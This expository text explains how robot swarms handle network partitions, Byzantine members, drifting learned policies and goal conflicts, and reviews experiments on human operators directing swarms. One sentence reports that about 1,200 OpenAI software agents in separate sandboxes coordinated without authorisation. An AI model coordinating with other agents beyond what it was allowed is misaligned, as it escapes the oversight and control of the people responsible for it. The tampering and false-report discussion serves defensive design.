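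This gives every robot the same entry, but it may not be the right one. Suppose the entry for aisle 4 has number 20 when the group splits. The six robots change it three times in the first minute, ending with "open" at number 23. Half an hour later the four find a spill and record "closed" at number 21. After they rejoin, every robot keeps "open" because the six changed the entry more often. The table also favours availability over consistency. A robot that reads an entry gets its own copy immediately and checks with its neighbours afterwards, so it can act on an old value in the meantime. An entry that no robot reads or writes after the reunion doesn't get updated.

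In 2015 simulations by Pinciroli and colleagues, up to 1,000 robots used the table to agree on the highest identity number among them. This took at most 15 steps of a tenth of a second each, even when three-quarters of messages were lost. But the losses were random and most robots had several neighbours, so messages could travel by other routes, which a partition would cut off. The robots also had no disagreements to resolve, because any robot that heard of a higher number could simply adopt it.

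*Conflict-free replicated data types*, or convergent data types, are kinds of data whose copies can always be merged without conflict. Their merging rule gives the same result regardless of the order in which the copies are merged or how many times the merge is repeated. One such rule takes the highest number, and another combines two lists into one that contains everything on either.

Counts need more care. Suppose the ten robots had moved 40 shelves before the split, and then the six moved 12 more and the four moved 5. The two groups report totals of 52 and 45. Keeping the higher total loses five shelves, and adding the totals gives 97, which counts the first 40 twice. If the record has a separate tally for each robot, the groups can keep the higher figure for each one and add those up to get the correct total of 57.

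Deletions also cause trouble, because a combined list brings back anything that only one group deleted. Berger, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics*, solved this for teams of rescue robots by recording what each group added and removed since their last common version. Their merged version is

merged = (common − (removed by A or by B)) + added by A + added by B.

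If group A replaces "aisle 1 is clear" with "spill in aisle 1" while group B replaces "pallet at the dock" with "pallet on shelf 9", the merged record contains both new facts and neither old one. But the formula compares facts only as text. If A had changed the pallet's location to shelf 2 while B changed it to shelf 9, every robot would end up with the same record, in which one pallet is on two shelves.

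### Who does the merging

If every robot merged the versions it received, each merge would create a new version for the others to merge, and this could go on forever. In the system of Berger and colleagues, the robots therefore elect one robot as "merge master". During a partition, each group elects its own. Robots regularly broadcast their status, so when the groups meet again they detect two merge masters, and the robot with the lowest identity number calls an election. Each robot votes for the candidate it chose last time if that candidate is still in contact, and otherwise for the candidate it has been connected to the longest. If candidates tie for the lead, the robots vote at random among them until one wins. The winner requests any versions it lacks and merges them two at a time.

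These elections have no quorum, so even a small group can elect a merge master. That is acceptable because the merge master only combines records. Two leaders who both hand out landing places could send two drones to the same spot, whereas two merge masters produce two versions that a later merge can still combine. (Having one robot control the others' movements after a merge is a different matter, and later experiments with physical robots have tried it.)

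A single merger can still fall behind. Berger and colleagues describe two robots that each change the record every 100 milliseconds. A message takes 10 milliseconds each way and a merge takes 85, so the merged version reaches the second robot after 105 milliseconds. By then the robot has just made its next change to the old version, and the merging never catches up. They propose that the second robot hold back its new change until the merged version arrives, then reapply the change to that version and publish the result.

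Contact that keeps breaking and returning causes repeated elections, and merging stops during each one. The method also assumes that the robots' clocks agree and that no robot sends false information. In 2021 the researchers used the whole system in a field study where several drones mapped an area in 3D for a rescue scenario.

### A door and two transports that cannot agree

Robots can exchange the events that led to their records, instead of merging the finished records, and each replay the full list. Furbach, Clorius and colleagues (2026) study such systems in *Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms (Technical Report)*. Every machine keeps a log and continues to work without a connection. When missing events arrive, the machine inserts them in an agreed order and recomputes its state from the beginning. If two forklifts answered the same request while separated,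 for example, all machines accept the earlier answer and ignore the later one.

Machines that replay the same log can reach different conclusions, because machines of different types may follow different events. Furbach and colleagues construct an example with two transport robots, a forklift and a door. A transport robot requests a part, the forklift puts one down and announces its position, and the transport robot confirms the pick-up. The door may close only between requests, and closing ends the job. To reduce messaging, the door doesn't follow the forklift's announcements.

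Transport A requests a part, the forklift delivers it, and A confirms the pick-up and requests another part. Transport B hasn't yet heard of A's confirmation, so it also confirms the first pick-up. The full log then looks like this:

| Event in the log | How the transports read it | How the door reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A requests a part | Request open | Request open |
| 2. The forklift announces the part's position | Part ready | Not followed |
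| 3. A confirms the pick-up | Request finished | Request finished |
| 4. A requests another part | Request open | Request open |
| 5. B confirms the first pick-up | Ignored, because the forklift hasn't answered the new request | New request finished |
| 6. The door closes | Ignored, because a request is open | Job over |

All the machines eventually hold all six events, but the transports are still waiting for a part and the door has finished for good. More communication can't help, because no machine is missing any information. Furbach and colleagues write that the swarm "cannot recover from this conflict". Nobody has reported this from a real warehouse. Furbach and colleagues built the example to show what goes wrong if designers combine their new, looser conditions for a valid design with an older way of reading logs.

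They give two remedies. The door could also follow the forklift's announcements, so that it would detect that the new request has no part yet and ignore event 5. But the number of extra subscriptions grows as designers join more systems together. They prefer to have each event carry a pointer to the latest turning point that led to it, such as a request that starts a new round. B's confirmation points to the first request. After event 4 the door accepts only events that point to the second request, so it ignores B's confirmation and stays open.

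The pointers work only if the design meets several conditions, which software can check before anyone switches the machines on. Only one type of machine may produce each type of event, and each event must determine what comes next. Every machine must follow the events that directly precede its own. Where the process can branch, every machine that the choice affects must follow all the alternatives. Where parallel branches meet again, it must follow the events that end them. Every loop must contain at least one event that all the machines involved follow.

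Under these conditions, Furbach and colleagues prove *eventual fidelity*, which means that once every event has reached every machine, they all agree on which events count, and those events form a permitted run of the process. Until then, the machines may act on different histories, and they will keep doing so if the partition never ends. The proof covers only the logs. If a disconnected door closes while an earlier request is still travelling towards it, the replay will cancel the closing in the log, but the door will reopen only if someone has programmed it to.

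### What can be merged and what cannot

Some actions during a partition need no later repair. *Complete CALM* (2026), which offers a general test for when a system needs coordination, gives the example of casting a ballot, a commitment each voter makes alone. Announcing the winner might need repair, because ballots on the other side of the partition could change the result.

Reports of explored places can be pooled, like ballots. If six robots searched the north of a forest and four searched the south, the combined list covers both areas. The groups need a common coordinate system, or their maps will be slightly misaligned. They should also record the time of each visit, because a lost hiker who walks south after the four robots have passed could end up in a place that the combined list marks as searched.

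Robots must all use the same rule to resolve competing task assignments. Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues (2019), in *Swarm Relays*, assigned tasks by an auction in which robots bid their distance to a target. The robots then settled the bids so that no robot got two tasks and no two robots got the same one. Two separated groups running this auction might each send a robot to the same target. After the groups rejoin, the closer robot can keep the task. The robots should compare their current distances instead of their earlier bids, because one that bid 40 metres an hour ago may now be almost there.

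Orders from people need a different rule. Suppose an operator can reach only the four and tells them to stop the whole mission, while the six continue to write routine orders with ever higher numbers. If the highest number wins, the groups will discard her stop order when they rejoin. To prevent this, designers can let a stop order outrank all other orders, even those with higher numbers, until an authorised person withdraws that particular stop. Conflicting goals and behaviour that each group has learned on its own are even harder to combine, because they may have no separate entries to compare.

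No rule can merge a physical act that both groups have carried out. If two drones spray the same field, the system can ignore one of the log entries, but the crops have still received a double dose. The designers have to deal with such acts before the split. They can require a quorum for each act, or assign it to a single named robot, in which case the act won't happen if that robot is lost. Sometimes they can redesign the act so that repeating it does no harm, for example by replacing "turn the valve a quarter turn" with "close the valve".

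If too many acts are of this kind, it may be better to keep the group together. Varadharajan and colleagues had robots form a chain from a ground station to the target, and limited each step so that neighbours stayed in communication range. If the safe range is 20 metres and two robots are 14 metres apart, each may move at most 3 metres, which keeps them in range even if they drive in opposite directions. They tested this in simulation with up to 100 robots, and then with seven wheeled and six flying ones. But a robot that passes messages along the chain isn't free for other work, and the chain can still break if several robots fail at once.

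### Members that send false information

A Byzantine robot can vote for one plan when talking to some robots and for another when talking to the rest. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that n members can reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Ten robots can therefore tolerate three Byzantine ones, and tolerating four would take thirteen.

The factor of three is easiest to explain when messages can be late. The f Byzantine members may never reply, so the group has to decide after hearing from n − f of its n members. But the missing members may be honest robots with slow radios, in which case all f Byzantine robots are among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. If three of ten robots are Byzantine, the group decides on seven replies, of which at least four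 are honest. If four are Byzantine, it has to decide on six replies, of which only two might be honest.

The bound comes with assumptions that a group of robots may not meet. Every robot must know the full list of members, no robot may pose as several, and a receiver must be able to tell who sent a message. If the robots pass messages through one another without signatures, there must be at least 2f + 1 separate routes between any two of them, or seven routes for three Byzantine robots. The line and the star from the theory of consensus can't tolerate even one Byzantine robot. Unforgeable signatures relax the bound if messages always arrive on time, but not if delays are unpredictable.

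Byzantine robots also weaken the quorum of six. Suppose a partition splits eight honest robots four and four, while two Byzantine robots can still reach both sides. Each side counts four honest votes and two false ones, so both reach six and pass a plan. A quorum of six is safe against only one Byzantine robot. Safety against three requires a quorum of seven, because any two sets of seven share at least four robots, at least one of which is honest. With a quorum of seven, neither group could change the shared plan after a six-four split.

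The groups could still agree on their own local affairs, such as where to wait. By the same bound, a group of six and a group of four each tolerate one Byzantine robot, so together they tolerate at most two, although the ten tolerated three before the split. If three robots are Byzantine, at least one group must contain two or more of them, which exceeds its limit. If two are Byzantine, both groups are safe only if each contains exactly one, which happens in about 53% of cases if the pair is random.

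A robot can also deceive the others when they rejoin. If their table keeps the entry with the highest Lamport number, one robot can attach an enormous number to a false entry and overwrite what everyone else recorded. Berger and colleagues attach a cryptographic signature to each new version of their record, but their 2021 system did not use the signatures because they assumed that all members were trustworthy. A signature would show which robot reported the aisle closed, but the others would still need a robot they trust to go and check whether it is.

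## How goals drift apart, in models and simulations

*Goal divergence* is a growing difference between what the units of one system are in effect pursuing. The definition includes "in effect" because people can observe only what units do, and units with the same goal sometimes act as though they had different ones. For example, a robot that reports a closed aisle may be sending false information, or it may have found a spill that the other robots missed. In both cases, it obstructs robots that still try to use the aisle.

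### Five causes that can look alike

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different information under the same goal | The units' records differ, and the units act alike once they share them | Share the records and check them |
| Outdated orders or software | A unit's order or software version is older than the current one | Cancel the old order or install the current version |
| Different local training | Orders, versions and records match, but the units respond differently to the same camera image | Train one policy on everyone's experience, or merge the policies, and test the result |
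| Different owners or assignments | Each unit follows valid instructions, and the instructions conflict | The owners agree, or somebody with authority over all of them decides |
| Tampering | Software or orders lack a valid signature, or reports contradict a trusted observation | Isolate the unit, inspect it, reinstall trusted software and replace its keys |

Suppose four of ten robots park across the entrance to aisle 4 and report a spill. They may have found one, or an intruder may have reprogrammed them to block the aisle and report a spill as cover. Their movements and messages would be the same either way, so the other six can't tell from these whether to accept the report or isolate the four. If they accept a false report, they will help keep the aisle closed, and sharing information will have spread the attack. If they isolate the four when the report is true, they lose the only correct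 record and may drive into the spill.

Comparing the four robots' software with a trusted copy would expose the reprogramming, but an intruder could also leave the software alone and fool the cameras with a shiny plastic sheet. To detect the sheet, somebody has to look at the floor or send a robot with a different kind of sensor. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, makes a similar point about groups. Some group states differ in stability, yet an observer can't distinguish them by behaviour alone.

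There is very little direct evidence of goal divergence in deployed robots. The closest evidence comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which up to 96 real robots pooled their experience to improve one shared policy. Individual robots could run different versions of the policy during training. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, even though a fault interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. But the researchers measured success by testing finished policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the results can't show whether robots running different versions pursued conflicting goals during training. Most other evidence comes from simulations and laboratories, where researchers deliberately trained a few copies separately.

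### How copies of one model separate

A robot's *policy* turns what its sensors detect into movements. A learned policy does this using *parameters*, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts to reduce errors on examples. Suppose two robots start with identical parameters, and one then trains on boxes in a bright hall and the other on bags in a dark one. Each training run fits the parameters to its own examples, and neither penalises changes that make the robots disagree.

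McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way to train one model on many mobile phones without collecting their data. The method, *federated averaging*, works in rounds. A server sends every device the same parameters, each device trains on its own data for a while, and the server averages the results:

θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

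Here θ₁ stands for the parameters that device 1 returns and n₁ for the number of examples it trained on. The next round starts from the average. In tests, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than one that combines the devices' work after every training step.

Letting the devices train for longer between averages saves communication, but it also lets their policies drift apart. Suppose devices in two halls train a policy with a single parameter, w. In the north hall the loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0. In the south hall it is 9(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10, and errors there count nine times as much. The total loss is lowest at w = 9. If the server averages after every small training step, w settles at 9. If the devices in each hall train until they stop improving, the server receives 0 and 10 and averages them to 5, where the total loss is 250 instead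 of 90. More rounds don't help, because each one ends with the same two numbers.

*SCAFFOLD* (2019) called this *client drift* and proved that it makes federated averaging slow and unstable when the devices' data differ. A partition makes the problem worse because separated groups keep training and can't average their models until they reconnect.

Averaging can also fail when two policies behave identically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* that a neural network's neurons can swap places without changing what the network does. Suppose robot A has one neuron that makes it turn right when there is an obstacle on the left, and a second that makes it turn left when there is an obstacle on the right. Robot B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. When a server averages the two networks, the right and left turns cancel in each neuron,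 and the merged robot never steers.

Wang and colleagues therefore match up the neurons before averaging. In simulation, they merged policies for 50 manipulation tasks and outperformed other merging methods by more than 50%. Merging still did no better than training on pooled data, and in a set of tool-use tasks, results gradually worsened as merges became rarer. The robots also have to be similar. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated hunting task in which only agents of the same kind could share policies, though different kinds could still share experiences they could interpret.

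### Merging robot policies since 2025

Recent work mostly uses *vision-language-action models*, large policies that take camera images and an instruction in words as input. They are first trained on data from many robots, and each site then trains its copy further for its own tasks.

In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a robot policy on different tasks and merged them with standard methods. Every merged policy had a success rate of zero. With four tasks, more than 75% of the parameters they examined were useful for only one task. They then redesigned the model so that most of it could be merged, and it succeeded in 90.0% of trials on a real robot arm. But the redesigned model keeps a separate final part for each task and uses the camera image to select the right one, so it is partly a collection of policies.

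Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, traced some of the trouble to the part of the model that converts between physical movements and internal numbers. Each copy had changed this conversion differently, as if one site had switched to inches while another kept centimetres. On 18 simulated household tasks, keeping the conversion fixed during training raised the average success of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. Merging only the copies relevant to the current task raised it to 64.7%, close to the 65.6% that the separate policies achieved.

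The best comparison between simulated and real robots comes from Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*. In simulation, they gave each of eight copies of a model five tasks and merged the copies by federated averaging. They then trained real arms to stack coloured cubes, at two sites in one experiment and three in another. The table also includes an earlier simulated test from *FedVLA* (2025).

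| Test | Success with federated averaging | Success with pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| *FedVLA*, simulation | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| Duan and colleagues, simulation, extensive earlier training | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Duan and colleagues, simulation, little earlier training | 75.3% | 90.0% |
| Duan and colleagues, real arms at two sites | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, real arms at three sites | 43.3% | 67.8% |

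The tests on real arms used the same extensively trained model that had matched pooled training in simulation. Duan and colleagues think the gap probably arose because the sites differed in more than their tasks. The arms were all the same make, but their calibration and their operators' habits differed so much that the wrist angles recorded at two sites were about 102° apart, on opposite sides of zero. The merged policy usually reached for the right cube but couldn't grip it firmly or stack it precisely, so the copies still shared a goal but had diverged in how they moved the arms.

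Larger differences between sites can make a merged policy almost always fail. *ForgeVLA* (2026) notes that drift is especially severe in robot learning because tasks, robot bodies and surroundings vary widely. In *Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026), success on one set of simulated tasks fell to nearly 0% when the copies' data differed most.

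Merging beat pooled training in one study of real robots that handle clothes. In *χ0*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) randomly divided the demonstrations of one task, trained a policy on each part and merged the policies. The merged policies succeeded more often at hanging up shirts than a policy trained on all the demonstrations. Random division probably leaves only accidental differences between the copies, which averaging cancels. The cube-stacking sites differed systematically, and robots that have spent a partition in different places are more like those sites. Yu and colleagues also leave open whether their method can merge policies for different tasks.

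Designers can also avoid averaging. *RoboFL* (2026) keeps each site's additions to the model separate and chooses among them according to the situation. On six tasks with real robot arms, it succeeded 59.17% of the time, about 12 percentage points more than a policy trained on pooled data and at least 23 points more than either of two methods that merge.

A merged policy's mistakes can look deliberate. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), merging a specialised policy with the general one it came from usually made it more robust in unfamiliar situations. But one arm that was supposed to wipe a whiteboard picked up the eraser and dropped it on the board, which an observer might mistake for the task it had been given.

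### Left, right and straight ahead

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar 4 metres away, and its centre must pass at least 0.8 metres to one side to clear it. While separated, one group of robots learned to steer 20° left and the other 20° right. Either turn moves a robot about 1.5 metres sideways by the time it reaches the pillar. If the groups are equally large, their average steering angle is 0°, and a robot that follows it drives into the pillar.

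A majority for one side doesn't necessarily help. If six robots learned to go left and four learned to go right, the average is (6 × 20° − 4 × 20°) / 10 = 4° to the left. That moves the robot only 0.28 metres sideways, so it still hits the pillar. It also hits the pillar if the split is seven to three. If the split is eight to two, it clears the pillar by five centimetres.

The same thing happens inside a single policy that learns from people who sometimes went left and sometimes right. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, point out that the average of the two detours leads into the obstacle. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested this with 100 demonstrations of pushing a block around an obstacle, half on each side. A policy that learned by averaging pushed the block forward into the obstacle. (Federated averaging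 combines parameters and not steering angles, so in a neural network the merged robot might do something else again. Only a test can show what.)

A safe policy has to choose one way around an obstacle. Peng and colleagues' method calculates the gaps between nearby obstacles, and a learned policy chooses one, taking its previous choice into account so that it doesn't keep switching. It succeeded in over 95% of simulated cases, while four methods that learned without the list of gaps succeeded in at most 43%. Policies that generate a range of possible movements can keep both detours as options. However, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these policies can cover two widely separated choices only by switching abruptly between them or by sometimes producing a movement in between.

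A robot can pass a pillar on either side, but two robots that meet head-on need to choose sides by the same rule. They pass each other if both keep to their own left, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they move towards the same wall and block each other again. The reunited groups therefore need a single rule, which could be either keeping left or keeping right.

### Conventions among language-model agents

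A rule of this kind, which works only because everyone follows it, is a *convention*. Researchers study how conventions arise with the *naming game*, in which agents meet in pairs, each pick a name from a list, and succeed if the names match. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of language-model agents play this game. The agents settled on shared names without anybody directing them. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference, so testing one agent would not have revealed which way the group leaned.

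A population doesn't always end up with one convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), language-model agents interacted with their neighbors in networks. Within about 200 rounds, the typical run had three or fewer conventions left, but only a minority of runs had settled on one. So lasting differences can appear among agents that nobody has retrained, tampered with or cut off.

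Critics suggest that the models might just be reproducing material about such games from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answer that they wanted to see how the populations behave in a well-established experiment, not whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions.

This limits what the simulations can show about physical machines. They make it plausible that robots with onboard language models and a memory of past encounters could develop local habits, such as which side to pass on. They give no estimate of how often this would happen or how long it would take. An agent in the game loses a point for a mismatch, but two robots with clashing rules block an aisle, which might draw attention to the problem much sooner. A robot that follows a fixed rule can't pick up a new one in this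 way.

Outside such games, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI software agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated without authorisation (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### When the goals themselves conflict

A coin toss can settle which side to pass on, because either will do, but it is a poor way to settle a conflict between goals. Suppose three agencies contribute drones to a rescue, and the drones have to agree on what to do together next. They can search the forest, relay radio messages for ground crews, or recharge.

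| Drones of | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service | Search | Relay | Recharge |
| Mountain rescue | Relay | Recharge | Search |
| Police | Recharge | Search | Relay |

Of three groups, two prefer searching to relaying, two prefer relaying to recharging, and two prefer recharging to searching, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

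Any counting method that treats all groups alike and all options alike must produce a three-way tie here. If we replace "search" with "relay", "relay" with "recharge" and "recharge" with "search" throughout the table, the fire service's ranking becomes mountain rescue's, mountain rescue's becomes the police's, and the police's becomes the fire service's. The table still holds the same three rankings, so the result must also stay the same, which is possible only if all three options are tied.

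If the drones vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, whichever option enters last wins. For example, searching beats relaying and then loses to recharging. The timing of radio messages could then decide the mission, or an intruder could decide it by delaying one proposal. Cycles are fairly rare with three groups and three options, occurring in one case in 18 if every ranking is equally likely. Giving each drone a vote, instead of each group, removes the cycle only if one group has at least half the drones.

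The drones could instead return to the last version of their goals that an authorised person approved. This works well when the differences come from outdated software, unwanted local training or tampering, because those differences are errors. But it discards anything useful the drones have learned since, and it can't resolve the agencies' dispute, because all three sets of orders are valid.

Letting one group's goals prevail is quick. The other groups might adopt the goals of whichever group has a quorum or is still in contact with the operator. But a quorum only prevents two conflicting plans from both passing, and the plan that passes may still be bad. If six units have received a faulty update and four haven't, the four will end up adopting the faulty goal.

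Bargaining takes into account how strongly each group prefers one option to another, which rankings leave out. Suppose each agency gives its first choice 10 points and its last choice 0. For their second choices, the fire service gives relaying 9 points, while mountain rescue gives recharging 3 and the police give searching 3. The agencies can divide the next hour among the options, and they all score nothing if they fail to agree. A rule that John Nash published in 1950 selects the division with the highest product of the three scores. Here that is about 37 minutes of relaying, 23 of recharging and no searching, largely because the fire service is almost as happy to relay as to search.

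Bargaining rewards exaggeration. If the fire service pretended that relaying was worth 0 to it, the same rule would set aside 25 minutes for searching, and the fire service would do better by its true scores. Bargaining is also the wrong response to a fault or an attack. Owners with valid claims can reasonably compromise with one another, but compromising with tampered drones gives the intruder part of what they wanted.

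A person with authority over all three groups can settle the dispute, and can consider facts that no score includes, such as a storm due within the hour. She needs to be in contact with the drones and to understand the dispute before their batteries run low, and the drones need a safe way to wait until she answers. Separate agencies may have no such person, in which case they would have to choose one before take-off, along with a deputy for any group she can't reach.

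## Experiments with human operators

A person who has to settle a dispute among drones may also have a hundred other units to look after. How many she can manage depends partly on how she gives them instructions.

### Four ways to direct a swarm

An operator who wants a hundred robots to search a burnt-out factory can choose from four kinds of methods, according to the survey by Kolling and colleagues.

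An operator can switch a swarm's behaviour by choosing from a library of ready-made programs, such as "spread out", "gather" or "head north". Every robot then runs that program until the next order. The operator's effort stays constant as the swarm grows, but only if the operator controls it as a single unit. If the operator splits it into groups with separate jobs, the effort grows with the number of groups, and faster than that if the groups interfere with each other. Kolling and colleagues expect most operators to need such groups.

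The operator can also change a parameter, such as the distance at which the robots repel one another. This takes one message, whatever the size of the swarm. But the effect is indirect, and she has to know which group behaviour a given value will produce. Designers usually fix these values before a swarm goes into service, and the survey found no detailed studies of operators who changed them during a mission.

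A third method is to place signals, usually virtual ones, in the environment. A beacon on the shared map might make any robot within 20 metres stop, or a virtual trail might fade like an ant's scent. The operator doesn't need to know where the robots are, and her effort depends on the size of the area instead of the number of robots. In one simulation, operators used virtual scent to control up to 50,000 robots.

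Finally, the operator can steer a few members and let the rest follow, within the theoretical limits on steering a swarm through one leader. Here too, her effort need not grow with the size of the swarm. But steering a leader by joystick takes continuous attention and a fast radio link, while switching a behaviour takes one message.

### Fan-out and the queue

When robots do separate jobs, engineers estimate the *fan-out*, which is the number of units one person can serve:

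fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot works acceptably by itself, and attention time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If unattended time is 50 seconds and attention time is 10 seconds, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can run, is six. While one robot works alone for 50 seconds, the operator can serve five others for 10 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

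An operator can handle six robots only if she never rests and they need her in strict rotation. In practice, robots need her at irregular intervals, sometimes several at once and sometimes none. If the time a robot runs unattended and the time she spends on it both vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, the usual assumption in queueing theory), she is idle for about a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs her waits 14 seconds on average. Six is therefore an upper limit, and Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, add that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

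A team of operators that shares one queue can fail abruptly. Suppose five operators support a fleet of robotaxis and each answers a request in 30 seconds, so they clear ten a minute. Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, and the cars send twenty requests a minute. The queue grows by ten a minute, and after 15 minutes 150 requests are waiting. A car that joins at that point will wait 15 minutes for a 30-second answer. Even if requests then fall to five a minute, the team needs half an hour to catch up.

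Waymo had a backlog of requests from its cars to human operators when the cars blocked streets in San Francisco. A company could hire enough operators for its busiest fifteen minutes of the year, but they would have little to do the rest of the time. It is cheaper to design the cars to need less help, or to give them somewhere safe to wait.

### Selection, beacons and no operator at all

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) reports the first experiment to compare two of the four methods. The 32 participants were mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Some used *selection*, drawing a box around robots on a screen and giving that group one of seven behaviours. The others used *beacons*, circles on the map that gave a behaviour to any robot inside them.

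People with information appeared at random places, and the robots had to find them and stay close enough to collect it. Uncollected information decayed. The robots also had to keep a chain of radio links back to their base. After 25 minutes of practice, each participant carried out seven five-minute missions on five maps, with 50 to 200 simulated robots. The researchers also ran five programs on the same task without an operator.

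With 100 robots, selection scored 779 points on average and beacons 627. A simple program, in which robots wandered at random and stopped beside anyone they detected, scored 847. The program's lead came from the open map. On maps with obstacles, selection scored 719, the program 695 and beacons 590.

The next table shows what share of the total information each method collected with 100 robots, for three of the five programs. In the last program, robots moved away from walls and one another, and called their neighbours when they found someone.

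| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random wandering | Wandering and stopping | Pushing apart and calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Cluttered | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 60.4% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Clutter and rooms, map not given | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 61.2% |

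On the open map, robots that bounced around at random beat the participants. On the last three maps, the two wandering programs had no significant advantage over the participants, who adapted better to obstacles. The program that pushed robots apart still beat the participants on every map.

An experienced operator's results suggest that much of the participants' trouble was lack of practice, so it would be wrong to conclude that people are bad at this task in general. This operator, who had helped to build the system, used selection on the map with corridors and rooms and collected 60% of the information, while the best of the five programs averaged 42%. However, this was a single run, and the same method collected only 50% on the last map.

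The experiment also tested whether an operator's effort stays constant as a swarm grows. The researchers gave larger swarms weaker robots, so that every swarm had about the same overall ability, and the programs did about equally well with all sizes. Participants did worse with larger swarms. According to the fitted trends, their scores fell by about 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons as the swarm grew from 50 to 200 robots. Their effort stayed constant, as predicted, since they gave no more orders than with smaller swarms, but each order affected more robots, which made their control coarser.

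Beacons were a coarse form of control. A typical beacon order changed the behaviour of 30 robots, compared with 10 for selection, and a badly placed beacon kept misdirecting robots until somebody removed it.

### When waiting helps

The fan-out estimate assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator ignores it. A swarm sometimes does better when left alone for a while, because its members need time to finish responding to the last order. Researchers call this *neglect benevolence*.

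Suppose robots spread evenly across 40 metres have to pass through a gap 10 metres wide. The operator first orders them to gather, and the width of the group halves every five seconds. If she sends them forward after five seconds, the group is still 20 metres wide and half the robots run into the wall. If she waits ten seconds, they all fit through, and waiting longer only wastes time.

The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes a search task in which operators who gave frequent orders did worse than those who let the swarm settle. This alone doesn't prove that waiting helped, since people whose search is going badly may give more orders. But researchers have also proved mathematically that the effect occurs in linear systems, which include the consensus model with fixed links. In another experiment, participants watched a swarm move into one formation and chose when to send it on to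 a second. Waiting was sometimes better than sending it at the earliest moment. Participants learned to act close to the best moment, though *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that they almost always acted too early.

A display that predicts the swarm's movement can help with timing, and it made up for some of the harm when researchers delayed the radio link. The operator may not need to see every robot. In another foraging experiment, people who saw only the swarm's centre and average heading did as well as people who saw every position. Sending only the centre and heading saves radio capacity, but if the swarm has split in two, its centre may be an empty spot between the halves.

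Neglect benevolence is no reason to delay an emergency stop, because the state of the formation doesn't matter if a robot is about to hit someone.

### An aid for choosing the order

Software might help people who find it hard to choose and time behaviours by making some of these decisions for them. Li and colleagues tested this with 21 participants, who guided ten simulated robots around obstacles to a goal. Before the robots moved, participants had to type a complete list of behaviours and durations, such as flocking east for ten seconds and then gathering for five. Eleven of them could instead type only the durations and let an algorithm find the best behaviours.

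The aid made no significant difference overall. The robots' paths totalled 1,013 units in the group with the aid and 1,057 in the group without it, and the average times were 176 and 184 seconds. Participants who had the aid used it for only 25.3% of their sequences. They also rated the system slightly less usable than the other group did, although this difference might be due to chance.

One cause was probably that, when the durations were too short to reach the goal, the aid minimized the robots' straight-line distance to it, even if that left them behind an obstacle. This correctly solved the problem the aid had been given, but it looked like a mistake to the participants. The aid could also take eight seconds to respond. The few people who used it often found shorter paths, but they had chosen to use it, so they may simply have been better planners.

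Li and colleagues suspect that people would rather switch behaviours as they watch the robots than plan a whole sequence in advance. An aid that suggested only the next step would fit that preference better.

### Influence without a single point of failure

An operator who can direct every robot in a swarm can also mislead them all. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to give the operator some influence without making the swarm depend on her.

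In one simulation, 100 robots choose a new base the way honey bees choose a nest. Scouts explore, then return to the hub and advertise the sites they have found, spending longer on good ones. Other robots follow the advertisements and inspect the sites themselves. Once enough robots meet at one site, the swarm commits to it.

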